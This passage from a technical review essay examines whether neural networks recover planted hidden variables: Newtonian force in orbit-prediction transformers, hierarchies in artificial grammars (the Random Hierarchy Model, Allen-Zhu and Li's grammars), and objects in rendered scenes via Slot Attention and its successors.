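The five absurd laws show that the transformer's force predictions were bad, but not that it contained several laws. Vafa and colleagues say the transformer behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same test set and the same network, which computes a single function. When predictions fit no simple formula, a formula search can easily return a different one for each set of points.

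Another difficulty is that no learner could recover the planets' masses from positions alone in the main data set. The planets do not affect one another or noticeably move their star, so a planet's mass has no noticeable effect on its path. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this with an easier version, in which two bodies of similar mass orbit each other and the network sees two labelled points from every test orbit, but the network still did poorly. The solar-system test also avoids the problem, because they rescaled the forces separately for each orbit.

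*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the bins. Each of the 7,000 symbols starts with random numbers, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the original network, the best linear fit between the learned numbers and the true coordinate had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into a fuzzy cloud. Newton's law depends on distance, which is hard to calculate when positions are represented this inaccurately.

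Liu and colleagues then trained smaller transformers on exact coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to correct their own errors. They varied how many past positions the network could see:

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network with a long view had in effect learned Kepler's description, and it also predicted better. The network with a short view had learned something closer to Newton's. But the short view makes the force almost unavoidable. For a small time step Δt, the next position is approximately

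r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, which equals the force in these simulations. A network that sees only two positions and predicts the third accurately has to calculate something very close to it. Liu and colleagues also used a single planet, one time step and a star of fixed mass, and they relied on linear probes, so they did not show that their networks would pass the inductive-bias test.

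*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the bins and the next-symbol objective but gave the network extra tasks during training. Training it to output each planet's angular momentum improved its forecasts, even though it no longer used that output when forecasting. Training it to predict how its own representation of a planet changes helped in some versions, including on a test with 25 force labels per orbit. But better physical estimates did not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable.

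### Why the board appeared and the force did not

The size of the state does not distinguish the successes from the failure. Scores on the inductive-bias test fell as the line grew from two positions to five, but probes recover an entire Othello board, which has far more possible states.

The strictness of the test explains more. Othello shows this most clearly because researchers have used both kinds of test on it. The test with arbitrary labels treats every board as a separate object. A network that represents 64 squares individually will naturally give similar labels to two boards that differ by one disc, which lowers its score. The test boards all came from different orders of the same ten opening moves, so many of them must have been similar. Vafa and colleagues also found that the network was more likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves, which suggests that it keeps mainly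 the information used to predict the next move.

Training on games helped when the new task was a simple function of the board. The pretrained transformer correctly predicted which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The low score for respecting state is harder to excuse, because two orders of play that lead to the same board should get the same label, and the pretrained transformer was no better at this than an untrained one. It represents the board, but when it learns a new task from 100 examples, it does not reliably ignore other information.

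All these networks learned to predict the next symbol, so the type of objective doesn't explain why the results differ either. The results depend on whether the network needs the chosen variable to predict the data. Legal moves in Othello depend on the board. An undisturbed planet follows the same ellipse forever, so a network that represents the ellipse and the planet's timing can predict every later position without calculating a force. The choice between ellipse and force therefore resembles the choice between labelling an Othello disc "mine" and labelling it "black", because in both cases the experimenters looked for one description when another worked equally well for the network.

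Under Wentworth's theory, the ellipse would be a better candidate for a natural latent than the force. Its size and direction are conserved and can be inferred from any sufficiently long stretch of the orbit, so they meet the redundancy condition, whereas the force is a local detail that changes along the path. The learner's failure to recover the force is therefore poor evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, although its muddled map of space is a real failure. A fairer test of whether learners recover Newton's law would use planets heavy enough to pull one another off their ellipses, so that Kepler's description would no longer predict their motion well.

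## Artificial grammars: learning a planted hierarchy

The hidden states in these experiments had little internal structure. An Othello board is 64 squares side by side, and each hidden Markov process had only a few states. Many human concepts, by contrast, have levels. A sentence consists of phrases, which consist of words. A picture of a leopard contains a head, which contains eyes and ears, which contain edges. If different learners converge on the same concepts, they should find the intermediate parts as well as the whole.

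Strings generated from an artificial grammar have known correct answers at every level of their hierarchy. A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a short string of other symbols, regardless of what is next to it. A program starts from a single symbol and applies rules until only visible symbols remain. This produces a string and a tree that records which symbol produced which, and each node of the tree is a planted variable. The learner sees the string and sometimes the top symbol, which serves as a label.

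### The Random Hierarchy Model

Much of the theory here rests on the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of grammars that Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). It has five parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the worked example below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n_c | Number of classes, the symbols at the top | 8 |
| v | Number of symbols in each lower level's vocabulary | 8 |
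| m | Number of rules for each symbol | 4 |
| s | Number of symbols that each rule produces | 2 |
| L | Number of levels | 3 |

A string has s^L visible symbols. The m groups that one symbol can produce are interchangeable, so Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues call them synonyms. The program draws the rules at random, except that no two symbols on a level may produce the same group, so every string has only one possible tree.

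A grammar with two classes, two levels and two rules per symbol is small enough to write out:

- Class 1 → PQ or RP
- Class 2 → QR or RQ
- P → ab or ca
- Q → bb or ac
- R → cb or ba

To produce a string of class 1, the program might pick RP, then ba for R and ca for P, which gives "baca". There are 16 possible strings. Nothing in the spelling shows that ab and ca are synonyms, but a learner can find out by counting how often each final pair occurs in each class:

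| Last two letters | Hidden symbol | Share of strings in class 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ab or ca | P | 100% |
| bb or ac | Q | 50% |
| cb or ba | R | 0% |

Synonyms always have the same share, because the class affects the letters only through the hidden symbol. A learner that replaces each pair with its hidden symbol halves the length of the string and can then repeat the count one level up.

### Why the data needed is n_c times m to the power L

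In larger grammars, the shares differ only slightly between groups, so the learner has to distinguish real differences from chance. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues estimate how much data this takes by comparing two quantities.

The first is the signal. Between a class and a given position at the bottom of the tree, the program makes L choices among m rules, so there are m^L routes. They end in mv different groups, so an average group lies at the end of m^L/(mv) routes. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about the square root of this average. The second quantity is the sampling noise. In a training set of P strings, a given group appears in a given position with a given class about P/(n_c m v) times, and this count also varies by about its square root. The signal emerges from the noise when the two averages are equal:

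P* ≈ n_c m^L.

The vocabulary size v cancels out.

With the values in the table, each string has eight symbols. The program chooses one of four rules at each of seven nodes, so there are 8 × 4⁷ = 131,072 possible strings. The 64 routes from a class to a given pair of positions lead to 32 possible symbol pairs, an average of two routes per pair, give or take 1.4. With P* = 8 × 4³ = 512 training strings, each pair also appears about twice with each class, give or take 1.4. The hierarchy should therefore start to become learnable from about 0.4% of the possible strings. P* is only a rough scale, because its derivation assumes that m and n_c are large. A fourth level would raise P* to 2,048 and the number of possible strings to 8.6 billion.

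The lowest level determines how much data a learner needs. Symbols higher in the tree correlate more strongly with the class, so a learner with enough data to merge the lowest synonyms also has enough for the levels above.

### Synonyms inside trained networks

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues trained networks on many such grammars and recorded the smallest training set that brought the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. For convolutional networks whose filters matched the groups in the grammar, this size closely followed n_c m^L and did not depend on v. Deep fully connected networks, which have no built-in grouping, needed about s^L times as much data. For a grammar with three levels of pairs, that is eight times as much.

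To see whether the networks had found the hidden symbols, the researchers swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations f changed:

sensitivity = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖².

Here x′ is the string x with synonyms swapped, and y is an unrelated string. A value of 1 means the swap changes the layer as much as a new string would, and 0 means the layer does not respond to the swap. The sensitivity fell as the training set grew, and the curves for different grammars coincided once the researchers divided the training set size by n_c m^L. In a three-level grammar, swaps at the lowest level stopped affecting layers from the second onwards, and swaps one level up stopped affecting layers from the third onwards. These changes all happened at about the same training set size.

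This test is demanding because it checks what the network has discarded. A probe could find a hidden symbol even in activations that also keep every letter. If a network classifies correctly and has low sensitivity, it has largely discarded the distinction between synonyms, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts for detail that has no effect elsewhere.

Networks had to be deep to learn the task. Two-layer networks needed a fixed fraction of all possible strings to bring their error down to even 70% of the guessing error. Deep networks also failed when trained in a "lazy" regime, in which the internal features barely move from their random starting values. Because these networks never learned the task, their failures are not counterexamples to convergence.

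A control by Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues shows that the hierarchy was learnable because some groups occur more often in some classes than in others. They built grammars in which every group occurs equally often in every class, so counting groups gives no information about the class. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of the possible strings, particularly when v was above 2. A planted hierarchy can therefore fully determine the labels without being learnable by ordinary training.

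The original argument was a calculation backed by experiments, and it included a proof only for a simplified network. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep convolutional networks can learn the model one level at a time from strings and labels alone. Each layer learns a proxy for the true rules that is good enough for the next layer to build on. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) proves that an algorithm can recover the hidden symbols by clustering groups according to their contexts and treating each cluster as a symbol of the next level.

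### Finding the tree without labels

Many of the classification experiments used m = v with pairs of symbols. Every possible string is then valid and equally likely, so the symbols are independent of one another, and a learner can detect the hierarchy only if it sees the labels as well as the strings.

With fewer rules, the strings themselves contain traces of the tree. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, hid the last symbol of each string and trained networks to predict it. Two symbols from the same group correlate most strongly, and the correlation drops by a step each time their lowest common ancestor moves up a level. The amount of data needed to detect a correlation through an ancestor at level ℓ is

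P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1)).

In the worked example, this gives 64, 1,024 and 16,384 strings for the three levels. Learning the top level now takes 32 times as many strings as it did with labels, because the evidence has to pass up one branch of the tree and down another.

Cagnetta and Wyart's transformers improved in steps, roughly at the predicted training-set sizes. In convolutional networks, the researchers also compared the effect of replacing a hidden symbol with the effect of keeping the symbol but redrawing everything below it. With little data, the internal representations changed about equally in both cases. Beyond the predicted sizes, the relevant layers changed almost only when the symbol was replaced, and this happened at progressively higher levels of the tree as the data increased.

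The hidden symbols fit Wentworth's definition of a good summary because, given a hidden symbol, the visible symbols below it add no information about the rest of the string. The hidden symbols are not quite natural latents, however. The symbols below a hidden symbol determine it exactly, but the rest of the string usually does not, so the redundancy condition fails.

### Reading tree nodes out of a transformer

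The Random Hierarchy Model is easy to parse because each group has only one possible parent. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wanted grammars that are hard to parse even for someone who knows the rules. Their grammars had seven levels, from the root at level 1 to the visible symbols at level 7. In the hard ones, every level below the root had only three distinct symbols. Each rule produced two or three symbols, and a short stretch could often come from several different parents. Typical strings had 200 to 350 symbols. Dynamic programming is the standard way to check whether such a string is valid. It finds the possible parents of each short stretch, then uses those results to find the possible parents of longer stretches.

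They trained a transformer with the GPT-2 design and about 86 million parameters to predict the next symbol, on 4.9 billion symbols in all. It could complete new strings correctly most of the time. They then fitted a linear probe to the last layer to identify, for each visible symbol, its ancestor at every level. These are the accuracies for the hardest grammar:

| Level | Next-symbol transformer (rotary positions) | DeBERTa | Untrained transformer |
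| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, just above the visible symbols | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 99.6% | 50% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 96.3% | 45% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 84.0% | 59% |
| 2, just below the root | 94.2% | 77.5% | 69% |

The untrained column shows how well the probe can predict ancestors without anything the transformer learned in training. Accuracy there is high near the root, probably because there are only three symbols to choose from and a symbol's position is a good clue to its ancestor. At every level, the trained transformer recovers most of the information this baseline misses, and on the easiest of the hard grammars it was right 100% of the time.

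DeBERTa learned from the same grammar by filling in missing symbols using the context on both sides. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the nearest 20 or so symbols are usually enough for this task, so the network rarely needs the nodes near the root. As with the Othello board and the planetary orbits, the network represents a variable best when its training task requires that variable.

The transformer also kept the information about each subtree at or near the subtree's final position. A probe that read only that position, or that position and its immediate neighbours, could identify the subtree's top symbol almost as well as one that read the whole string. Attention from the end of one subtree favoured the ends of the nearest earlier subtrees, which is where a dynamic programming algorithm would find the partial results it needs. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the network largely mimics dynamic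 programming, but their evidence is that the storage and attention patterns match those of the algorithm. Editing a stored node and seeing the predictions change, as researchers did with Othello discs, would be stronger evidence.

Allen-Zhu and Li say they chose grammars with a "canonical representation", meaning tidy layers, to get the cleanest results. They rejected a grammar of English for the main experiments because its sentences were short and a network with about 100,000 parameters could learn it. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that transformers can represent grammars of fixed depth in a way compatible with linear probes. However, training does not always find a solution that a network can represent, as the Game of Life networks showed.

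### Predictions for real text

Cagnetta and Wyart tested one prediction from the grammar on real language. If correlations fade with distance, a model can detect only the short-range ones from a small training set, so it can use only a limited stretch of context however much it receives. In Shakespeare's plays, the correlation between characters t places apart fell roughly as t^(−1.4). The usable context should then grow as P^(1/2.8), where P is the amount of training text, so doubling the context takes about seven times as much text. They trained small transformers on more than a million characters, with context windows of different lengths. The losses levelled off where predicted, and the curves for different windows coincided after rescaling. They found the same result with Wikipedia articles.

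In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used this to predict how fast a language model improves with more data. If correlations between tokens (words or pieces of words) fade with distance at rate β, and extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token at rate γ, then the gap between the loss and its minimum should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)), where P is the amount of training data.

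| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyStories (short stories written by language models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The exponents measured in training agreed with these within error, for fits to up to 10 of the first 12 data points on TinyStories and all 8 on WikiText. Doubling the data removes about 12% of the excess loss on TinyStories and 9% on WikiText.

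This is an impressive prediction with no adjustable parameters, but it provides little evidence about hidden trees. The formula uses only the two decay rates, so any text with the same rates would give the same exponent, whether or not a tree produced it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues also had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, although several designs gave consistent values. The experiments reached a usable context of a few tens of tokens, far below that of current commercial models.

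Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, tested how well a tree structure can model text. They built "tree-grams", models that predict the next token by merging neighbouring tokens step by step up a tree, using hidden features learned from the text. On TinyStories, tree-grams matched the best estimate of the achievable loss for stretches of up to about eight tokens. Beyond that, they fell behind deep transformers of the same size. Das and colleagues note that poor optimization could explain the gap. The simplest reading is still that a fixed tree describes short phrases well but longer passages less well.

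### Predictions for images

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues first made a rough estimate for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, the formula gives between 1,250 and about 34,000 training images, which they call comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody knows how many levels or synonyms per feature photographs have. With four levels and the same range of synonyms, the formula gives 6,250 to about 506,000, so the agreement is weak evidence.

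Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. They examined what happens when noise is added to an image and the model then removes it. For the Random Hierarchy Model, they calculated the best possible denoising exactly. They predicted that as the noise increases, the low-level symbols change gradually, but the class stays recoverable up to a threshold and is then suddenly lost.

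The threshold exists only if the error rate shrinks at each level up the tree. Any of the s symbols in a group could be wrong. If one is, the group is still valid with a probability of about f = m/v^(s−1), and otherwise the error is detectable because the group breaks the rules. Each level therefore multiplies a small error rate by about sf. In the main calculation of Sclocchi and colleagues, v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, so sf is ½ and the error rate halves at each level. In the worked example above, sf is 1, which is the boundary between shrinking and growing errors.

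They then applied the procedure to 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and compared how each layer of a trained image classifier represented the originals and the results. Around the middle of the noise range, the classifier's final output changed abruptly, while its early layers changed smoothly. Beyond that point, the originals and results were most similar in the early layers, as the theory predicts. In one example, a sofa's armrests had the shape of the original car's headlights.

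The thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a related test with 344 images and 128 runs for each. At 60 to 70% of the noise range, where the class changes, the alterations to an image became correlated across its whole area. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that earlier theories of such transitions did not consider hierarchical data and contain no such growing correlations.

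This is stronger evidence for a hierarchy in images than the CIFAR-10 estimate, because a model without levels would not obviously predict it. However, Sclocchi and colleagues didn't know the true hierarchy behind the photographs, so they used the classifier's layers as a substitute for the levels of the tree. The results support some kind of hierarchy, with coarse features above fine ones, but don't identify any node in it.

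### Random rules on a fixed tree

Because the rules are drawn at random, the builder does not choose which strings are synonyms, such as ab and ca, and cannot accidentally build human concepts into the groups. The results also hold across many grammars, which makes them less likely to depend on one convenient example. Since the groups correspond to no human concept, the results are evidence about convergence but not about human-compatibility.

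The builder still chose everything else about the Random Hierarchy Model. Every branch has the same length, every symbol has the same number of equally likely rules, and no group is ambiguous. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that real text violates these assumptions and that the neat steps come from the fixed tree. The best-performing convolutional networks had the tree's shape built into their filters, so they had to learn only the rules. The fully connected networks and transformers are better evidence because they had no built-in grouping.

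Researchers have begun to relax some of these choices. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes an extension in which some rules at one level are much more common than others. Das and colleagues let their tree-grams choose among many tree shapes at each level, and could discard up to 95% of the shapes with little effect on the predictions. A few shapes therefore seem to predominate in the text, although every candidate was still a tree. For images, Sclocchi and colleagues cite work that decomposes pictures into patterns at different scales and finds connections that do not form a tree, though they suspect the result may depend on the chosen variables.

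The fixed tree also rules out competing explanations. In the harder grammars, a learner can hardly predict well without something like the hidden nodes. Cagnetta and Wyart cite earlier experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler, non-hierarchical rule. Neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently favored the hierarchical grammar. Networks can therefore recover a planted tree when they need one to predict well, but they do not reliably prefer trees when another explanation fits the data equally well.

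## Rendered scenes: separating an image into objects

The symbols in an artificial grammar reach the learner one at a time, already separated, but in a picture the learner also has to work out which pixels belong together. Researchers study this problem with rendered scenes. A program makes a random list of objects, places them in a virtual space and calculates the image a camera would record. The planted variables are the list and each object's mask, which is the set of pixels where that object is visible. The learner receives only the images.

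### What the programs plant

These are the most common collections, in order of difficulty:

| Collection | Objects per scene | What the objects look like | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-dSprites | Up to 5 | Flat shapes, each in a single colour | Plain |
| CLEVR | 3 to 10 | Cubes, spheres and cylinders in 8 colours, rubber or metal | One grey backdrop |
| ClevrTex | 3 to 10 | 4 shapes in 60 materials, such as brickwork, rocks and fabric | The same 60 materials |
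| MOVi-C | 3 to 10 | About 1,000 scanned real objects | Detailed real scenes |

*ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) added textures because methods had become so good at CLEVR that their results on it no longer showed which was better. It also has several variants, including one with plain objects on textured backgrounds. In another, called Camo, all objects in a scene have the same material as the background, so only light, shadow and perspective reveal them.

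In CLEVR, an object's colour is close to a natural latent for the patches of its surface. Every patch shows the colour, with some variation from shading, and two patches have little else in common. Patches on different objects share almost nothing, because the program sets each object's properties separately. In ClevrTex, the material plays the same role, but recognising it takes a larger patch, since a few pixels of brickwork might show only mortar.

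### How Slot Attention works

The standard method comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It is an autoencoder whose narrow layer consists of K separate lists of numbers, called slots. For CLEVR scenes with at most six objects, they used seven slots. The network processes an image as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features. Each feature is a list of numbers that describes one small area and its position.
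2. The program draws K starting slots at random from the same learned bell curve, so no slot starts with a special role.
3. The network calculates a score Mᵢⱼ for how well each feature i matches each slot j. It then divides each feature among the slots: shareᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).
4. Each slot takes the average of all the features, weighted by its shares, and a small network updates the slot with this average.
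5. The matching and updating repeat, for three rounds in training.
6. A decoder turns each slot, on its own, into a full-size picture and a mask. The masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and the sum of the pictures, weighted by their masks, is the reconstruction.

Training reduces the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original image.

The slots compete because their shares of each feature must add up to 1. If two slots have matching scores of 2 and 0 for a feature, the higher-scoring slot gets 88% of it and the other gets 12%. The higher-scoring slot then moves towards that feature and usually gets more of it in the next round, so small random differences at the start grow until the slots hold different regions. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which assigns points to the nearest of several centres and then moves each centre to the middle of its points.

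All slots share the same weights, so an experimenter can add more after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a network on scenes with up to six objects, then gave it 11 slots, and it still separated the objects in scenes with up to ten.

Two earlier models from 2019, MONet and IODINE, also represent every object in the same format, but they encode and decode each image several times. IODINE decodes its current estimate, compares the result with the image and revises the estimate. Training IODINE on CLEVR took about seven days on eight processors, compared with 24 hours for Slot Attention.

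None of these methods receives masks or labels. But their designers built in the assumption that a scene consists of a limited number of interchangeable objects, each of which accounts for its own part of the image, so the learner only has to discover what those objects are.

### The foreground adjusted Rand index

Most studies score the predicted masks with the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of pixels. Let N be the number of pairs in total, A the number in which both pixels belong to the same true object, B the number in which both belong to the same predicted segment, and S the number for which both are true. A random segmentation with segments of the same sizes would give S ≈ AB/N, so the index is

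ARI = (S − AB/N) / (½(A + B) − AB/N).

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for a perfect match between the predicted and true segmentations and about 0 for a random one. The foreground version removes every pixel labeled as background in the true segmentation before scoring.

For example, a 4 × 4 image might have one three-pixel object in the left half and another in the right half. Removing the background leaves six pixels, which form 15 pairs. In six of those pairs, both pixels belong to the same object, so N = 15 and A = 6.

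Suppose one learner cuts the image down the middle. Each object falls entirely within one segment, so B = S = 6 and the score is a perfect 1. A second learner outlines both objects exactly, except that it assigns one pixel of the right-hand object to the left-hand one. Its segments contain four and two foreground pixels, so B = 6 + 1 = 7 and S = 3 + 1 = 4. The score is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32.

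Another common measure, intersection over union, divides the number of pixels that two masks share by the number that at least one of them covers. It ranks the two learners the other way round:

| Learner | Foreground ARI | Intersection over union for the two objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts the image in half | 1.00 | 0.38 and 0.38 |
| Outlines the objects, with one pixel wrong | 0.32 | 0.75 and 0.67 |

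Real objects have thousands of pixels, so one wrong pixel barely lowers the score. Cutting the image in half gets a perfect score whatever the image's size.

### Plain scenes and textured scenes

On plain scenes, Locatello and colleagues obtained these foreground scores, in percent:

| Method | CLEVR, up to 6 objects | Multi-dSprites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 |
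| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 |
| Ordinary network in place of Slot Attention | 60.4 | 60.3 |

The last row shows that the competition between slots matters, because the rest of that network was the same.

Slot Attention still scored 98.5% after being retrained on greyscale CLEVR images to test whether it depended on colour. But greyscale objects still differ in brightness, and each is fairly uniform. A version of Multi-dSprites with only white shapes on black is a stricter test, and Slot Attention scored 69.4% on it. That version is also harder for any learner, because overlapping white shapes merge into one region.

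Colour alone could not explain the results on CLEVR either. If each of six objects independently gets one of eight colours, at least two share a colour 92% of the time, so the network must also use position. But a rule such as "one patch of uniform colour in one place" would still correctly pick out nearly every CLEVR object.

ClevrTex separates this rule from the true objects. Karazija and colleagues retrained the methods on it and then tested those same networks on Camo. Each cell gives the foreground ARI, then the mean intersection over union with the background included, both in percent:

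| Method | CLEVR | ClevrTex | Camo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slot Attention | 95.9 / 36.6 | 62.4 / 22.6 | 57.5 / 19.8 |
| IODINE | 93.8 / 45.1 | 59.5 / 29.2 | 36.3 / 17.5 |
| MONet | 54.5 / 30.7 | 36.7 / 19.8 | 12.4 / 10.5 |
| GNM | 65.1 / 59.9 | 53.4 / 42.3 | 15.7 / 17.6 |

Karazija and colleagues inspected the masks and found that those from MONet, IODINE and Slot Attention mostly followed regions of even colour. On Camo, methods that had partly worked on ClevrTex tended to separate the lighter parts of a scene from the darker ones. Slot Attention's foreground score of 57.5% on Camo therefore makes its masks look much better than they were.

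Slot Attention has low overlap on plain CLEVR because it usually spreads the uniform background over all its slots, which makes every mask too large. According to Locatello and colleagues, this does not stop the slots from separating the objects. Overlap was much higher (62.6%) on plain objects with textured backgrounds, perhaps because a detailed background is harder to divide among slots. Intersection over union can therefore understate how well a network separates objects, while the Rand index can overstate it.

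On ClevrTex, GNM, which cuts compact patches out of the image, had the best overlap but some of the worst reconstructions. MONet had the most accurate reconstructions but less than half of GNM's overlap. The autoencoders trained on magnets had a similar problem, because training for reconstruction favors detail whether or not it matters for anything else.

### Why the methods failed on photographs

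Yang and Yang, in *Promising or Elusive?* (2022), trained more than 130 networks to test whether methods for separating images into objects work on real images. They used Slot Attention, IODINE, MONet and an older method called AIR on three synthetic datasets and three real ones. They simplified the real images by cropping them to about two to six objects and blanking out the background. A mask counted as correct only if its intersection over union with a true object was above 0.5. They did not use the Rand index because methods reach its maximum too easily.

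All four methods did reasonably well on the synthetic images and failed on the real ones. Yang and Yang looked for the cause with four measurements:

- how much the brightness changes from pixel to pixel within an object
- how concave the object is, which is 1 minus its area divided by the area of the smallest convex shape around it
- how similar the average colours of the objects in one image are
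- how much the objects in one image differ in size

Real objects were more textured, more concave and more varied in size than synthetic ones, and more similar to one another in colour. Yang and Yang tested whether these differences caused the failure by editing the photographs and training new networks on them. For example, they filled each object with its average colour or extended it to its convex outline.

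They concluded from these experiments that the methods failed mainly because of the differences in appearance and geometry. In a longer version of the study, *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, Yang and Yang (2023) used seven measurements, some describing the background, and again found that existing methods failed on real images.

Editing the photographs is a good test of the cause because it changes one property of the objects and leaves the others largely unchanged. Slot Attention finds compact, evenly coloured regions that contrast with their neighbours. In CLEVR those regions are the objects, so success showed that the method had found a variable that coincides with objects in that world. The grammar experiments were similarly ambiguous when a hierarchical rule and a simpler one both fitted the training data.

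### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) traces the problem to the training objective. A network that reconstructs pixels can reduce its error quickly by getting the colours right, so training does little to make it learn anything else about objects. The paper's method, DINOSAUR, keeps Slot Attention but reconstructs the features of a second network, DINO, which was already trained on a large collection of unlabelled photographs. These features vary much less within an object than pixels do.

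DINOSAUR found objects of many sizes and shapes in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, where ordinary Slot Attention produced regions unrelated to the objects. Two controls show that the improvement came from reconstructing DINO's features rather than pixels. When Slot Attention received DINO's features as input but was still trained to reconstruct pixels, it divided the images into stripes. When the encoder had no pretraining but the target was still DINO's features, the method worked about as well as it did with a pretrained encoder.

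They also replaced DINO with three other pretrained networks. MoCo-v3 and MSN, like DINO, learn to give matching outputs for altered copies of an image, while MAE learns to fill in hidden patches.

| Network that supplied the target features | Foreground ARI on COCO | Mean best overlap on COCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 40.9 | 27.9 |
| MoCo-v3 | 40.4 | 28.1 |
| MSN | 40.7 | 27.6 |
| MAE | 37.7 | 28.1 |

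The mean best overlap is the highest intersection over union between each true object and any predicted mask, averaged over the true objects. The near-identical scores are some evidence for convergence, since MAE's training task differs considerably from the others. But all four networks had the same design and were trained on the same photographs, and similar scores do not prove that their masks agreed.

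The masks were also far from accurate. On PASCAL VOC, another collection of photographs, DINOSAUR had to outline objects and group them into classes. Its mean intersection over union was 37.2%, compared with 50.0% for COMUS, a method that trains an extra segmentation network. Part of this gap may arise because DINOSAUR's masks have only 14 × 14 cells before enlargement, too few to outline a small object closely.

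### Have segmentation models solved the problem?

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that the separation problem is largely solved, though not by slots. General segmentation models such as Segment Anything (SAM) and HQES divide almost any image into masks, and a separate network can then encode each masked region on its own. Rubinstein and colleagues compared them with slot methods on MOVi-C and on MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23 objects per scene:

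| Method | Mean best overlap, MOVi-C | Mean best overlap, MOVi-E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOSAUR | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| SlotDiffusion | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 73.5 | 69.7 |

SAM and HQES had no training on these collections, whereas the fine-tuned version of DINOSAUR did.

The argument is convincing as engineering advice, but it has little bearing on whether learners converge on objects by themselves. SAM and HQES learned from masks that people drew or that models trained on such masks produced, so their training data already included human judgements about what counts as an object.

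Rubinstein and colleagues also question the purpose of separating objects. They found little evidence for the common claims that object-based representations let networks learn from fewer examples and help to identify causes. In their own tests, masks helped networks classify objects on misleading backgrounds, and HQES's masks helped more than fine-tuned DINOSAUR's. But choosing the mask that contained the main object remained difficult, and in one version of the test they used the correct label to choose it.

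*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds on slots for planning, where a system needs to track individual objects. The old weakness remains. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe slot methods as too sensitive to low-level features and poor at capturing contours and shapes.

### When objects can be identified

A latent variable is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it, apart from harmless changes such as relabelling. No method can identify the latent variables behind arbitrary images without assumptions about how the images are generated. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) describe each object by its own group of numbers and treat the image as a smooth, invertible function of all the groups. They prove that objects are identifiable under two assumptions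 about the program that renders the scene.

Compositionality means that each pixel responds to small changes in at most one object.

Irreducibility means that no object consists of two parts that vary separately. Divide an object's pixels into any two sets, P and Q, and let r(P) be the number of independent ways in which the pixels in P can change as the object's numbers change. Irreducibility then requires that

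r(P ∪ Q) < r(P) + r(Q),

so the two sets always have some information in common.

If the learner is also invertible and compositional, each of its slots must represent exactly one object. The result does not determine the order of the slots or how each slot encodes its object. The proof allows objects to be statistically dependent, as when cups tend to appear with saucers.

Suppose three numbers describe a rendered car: its position, its body colour and the angle of its wheels. The wheel pixels depend on position and angle, and the body pixels depend on position and colour. Counted separately, the two groups of pixels depend on 2 + 2 = 4 numbers, but together they depend on only 3 because they share the position. The wheels and body therefore belong to one object. If the wheels can also lie on the ground away from the car, they need their own position. The combined count is then 4, the same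 as the separate count, so the wheels and body are two objects under the theorem.

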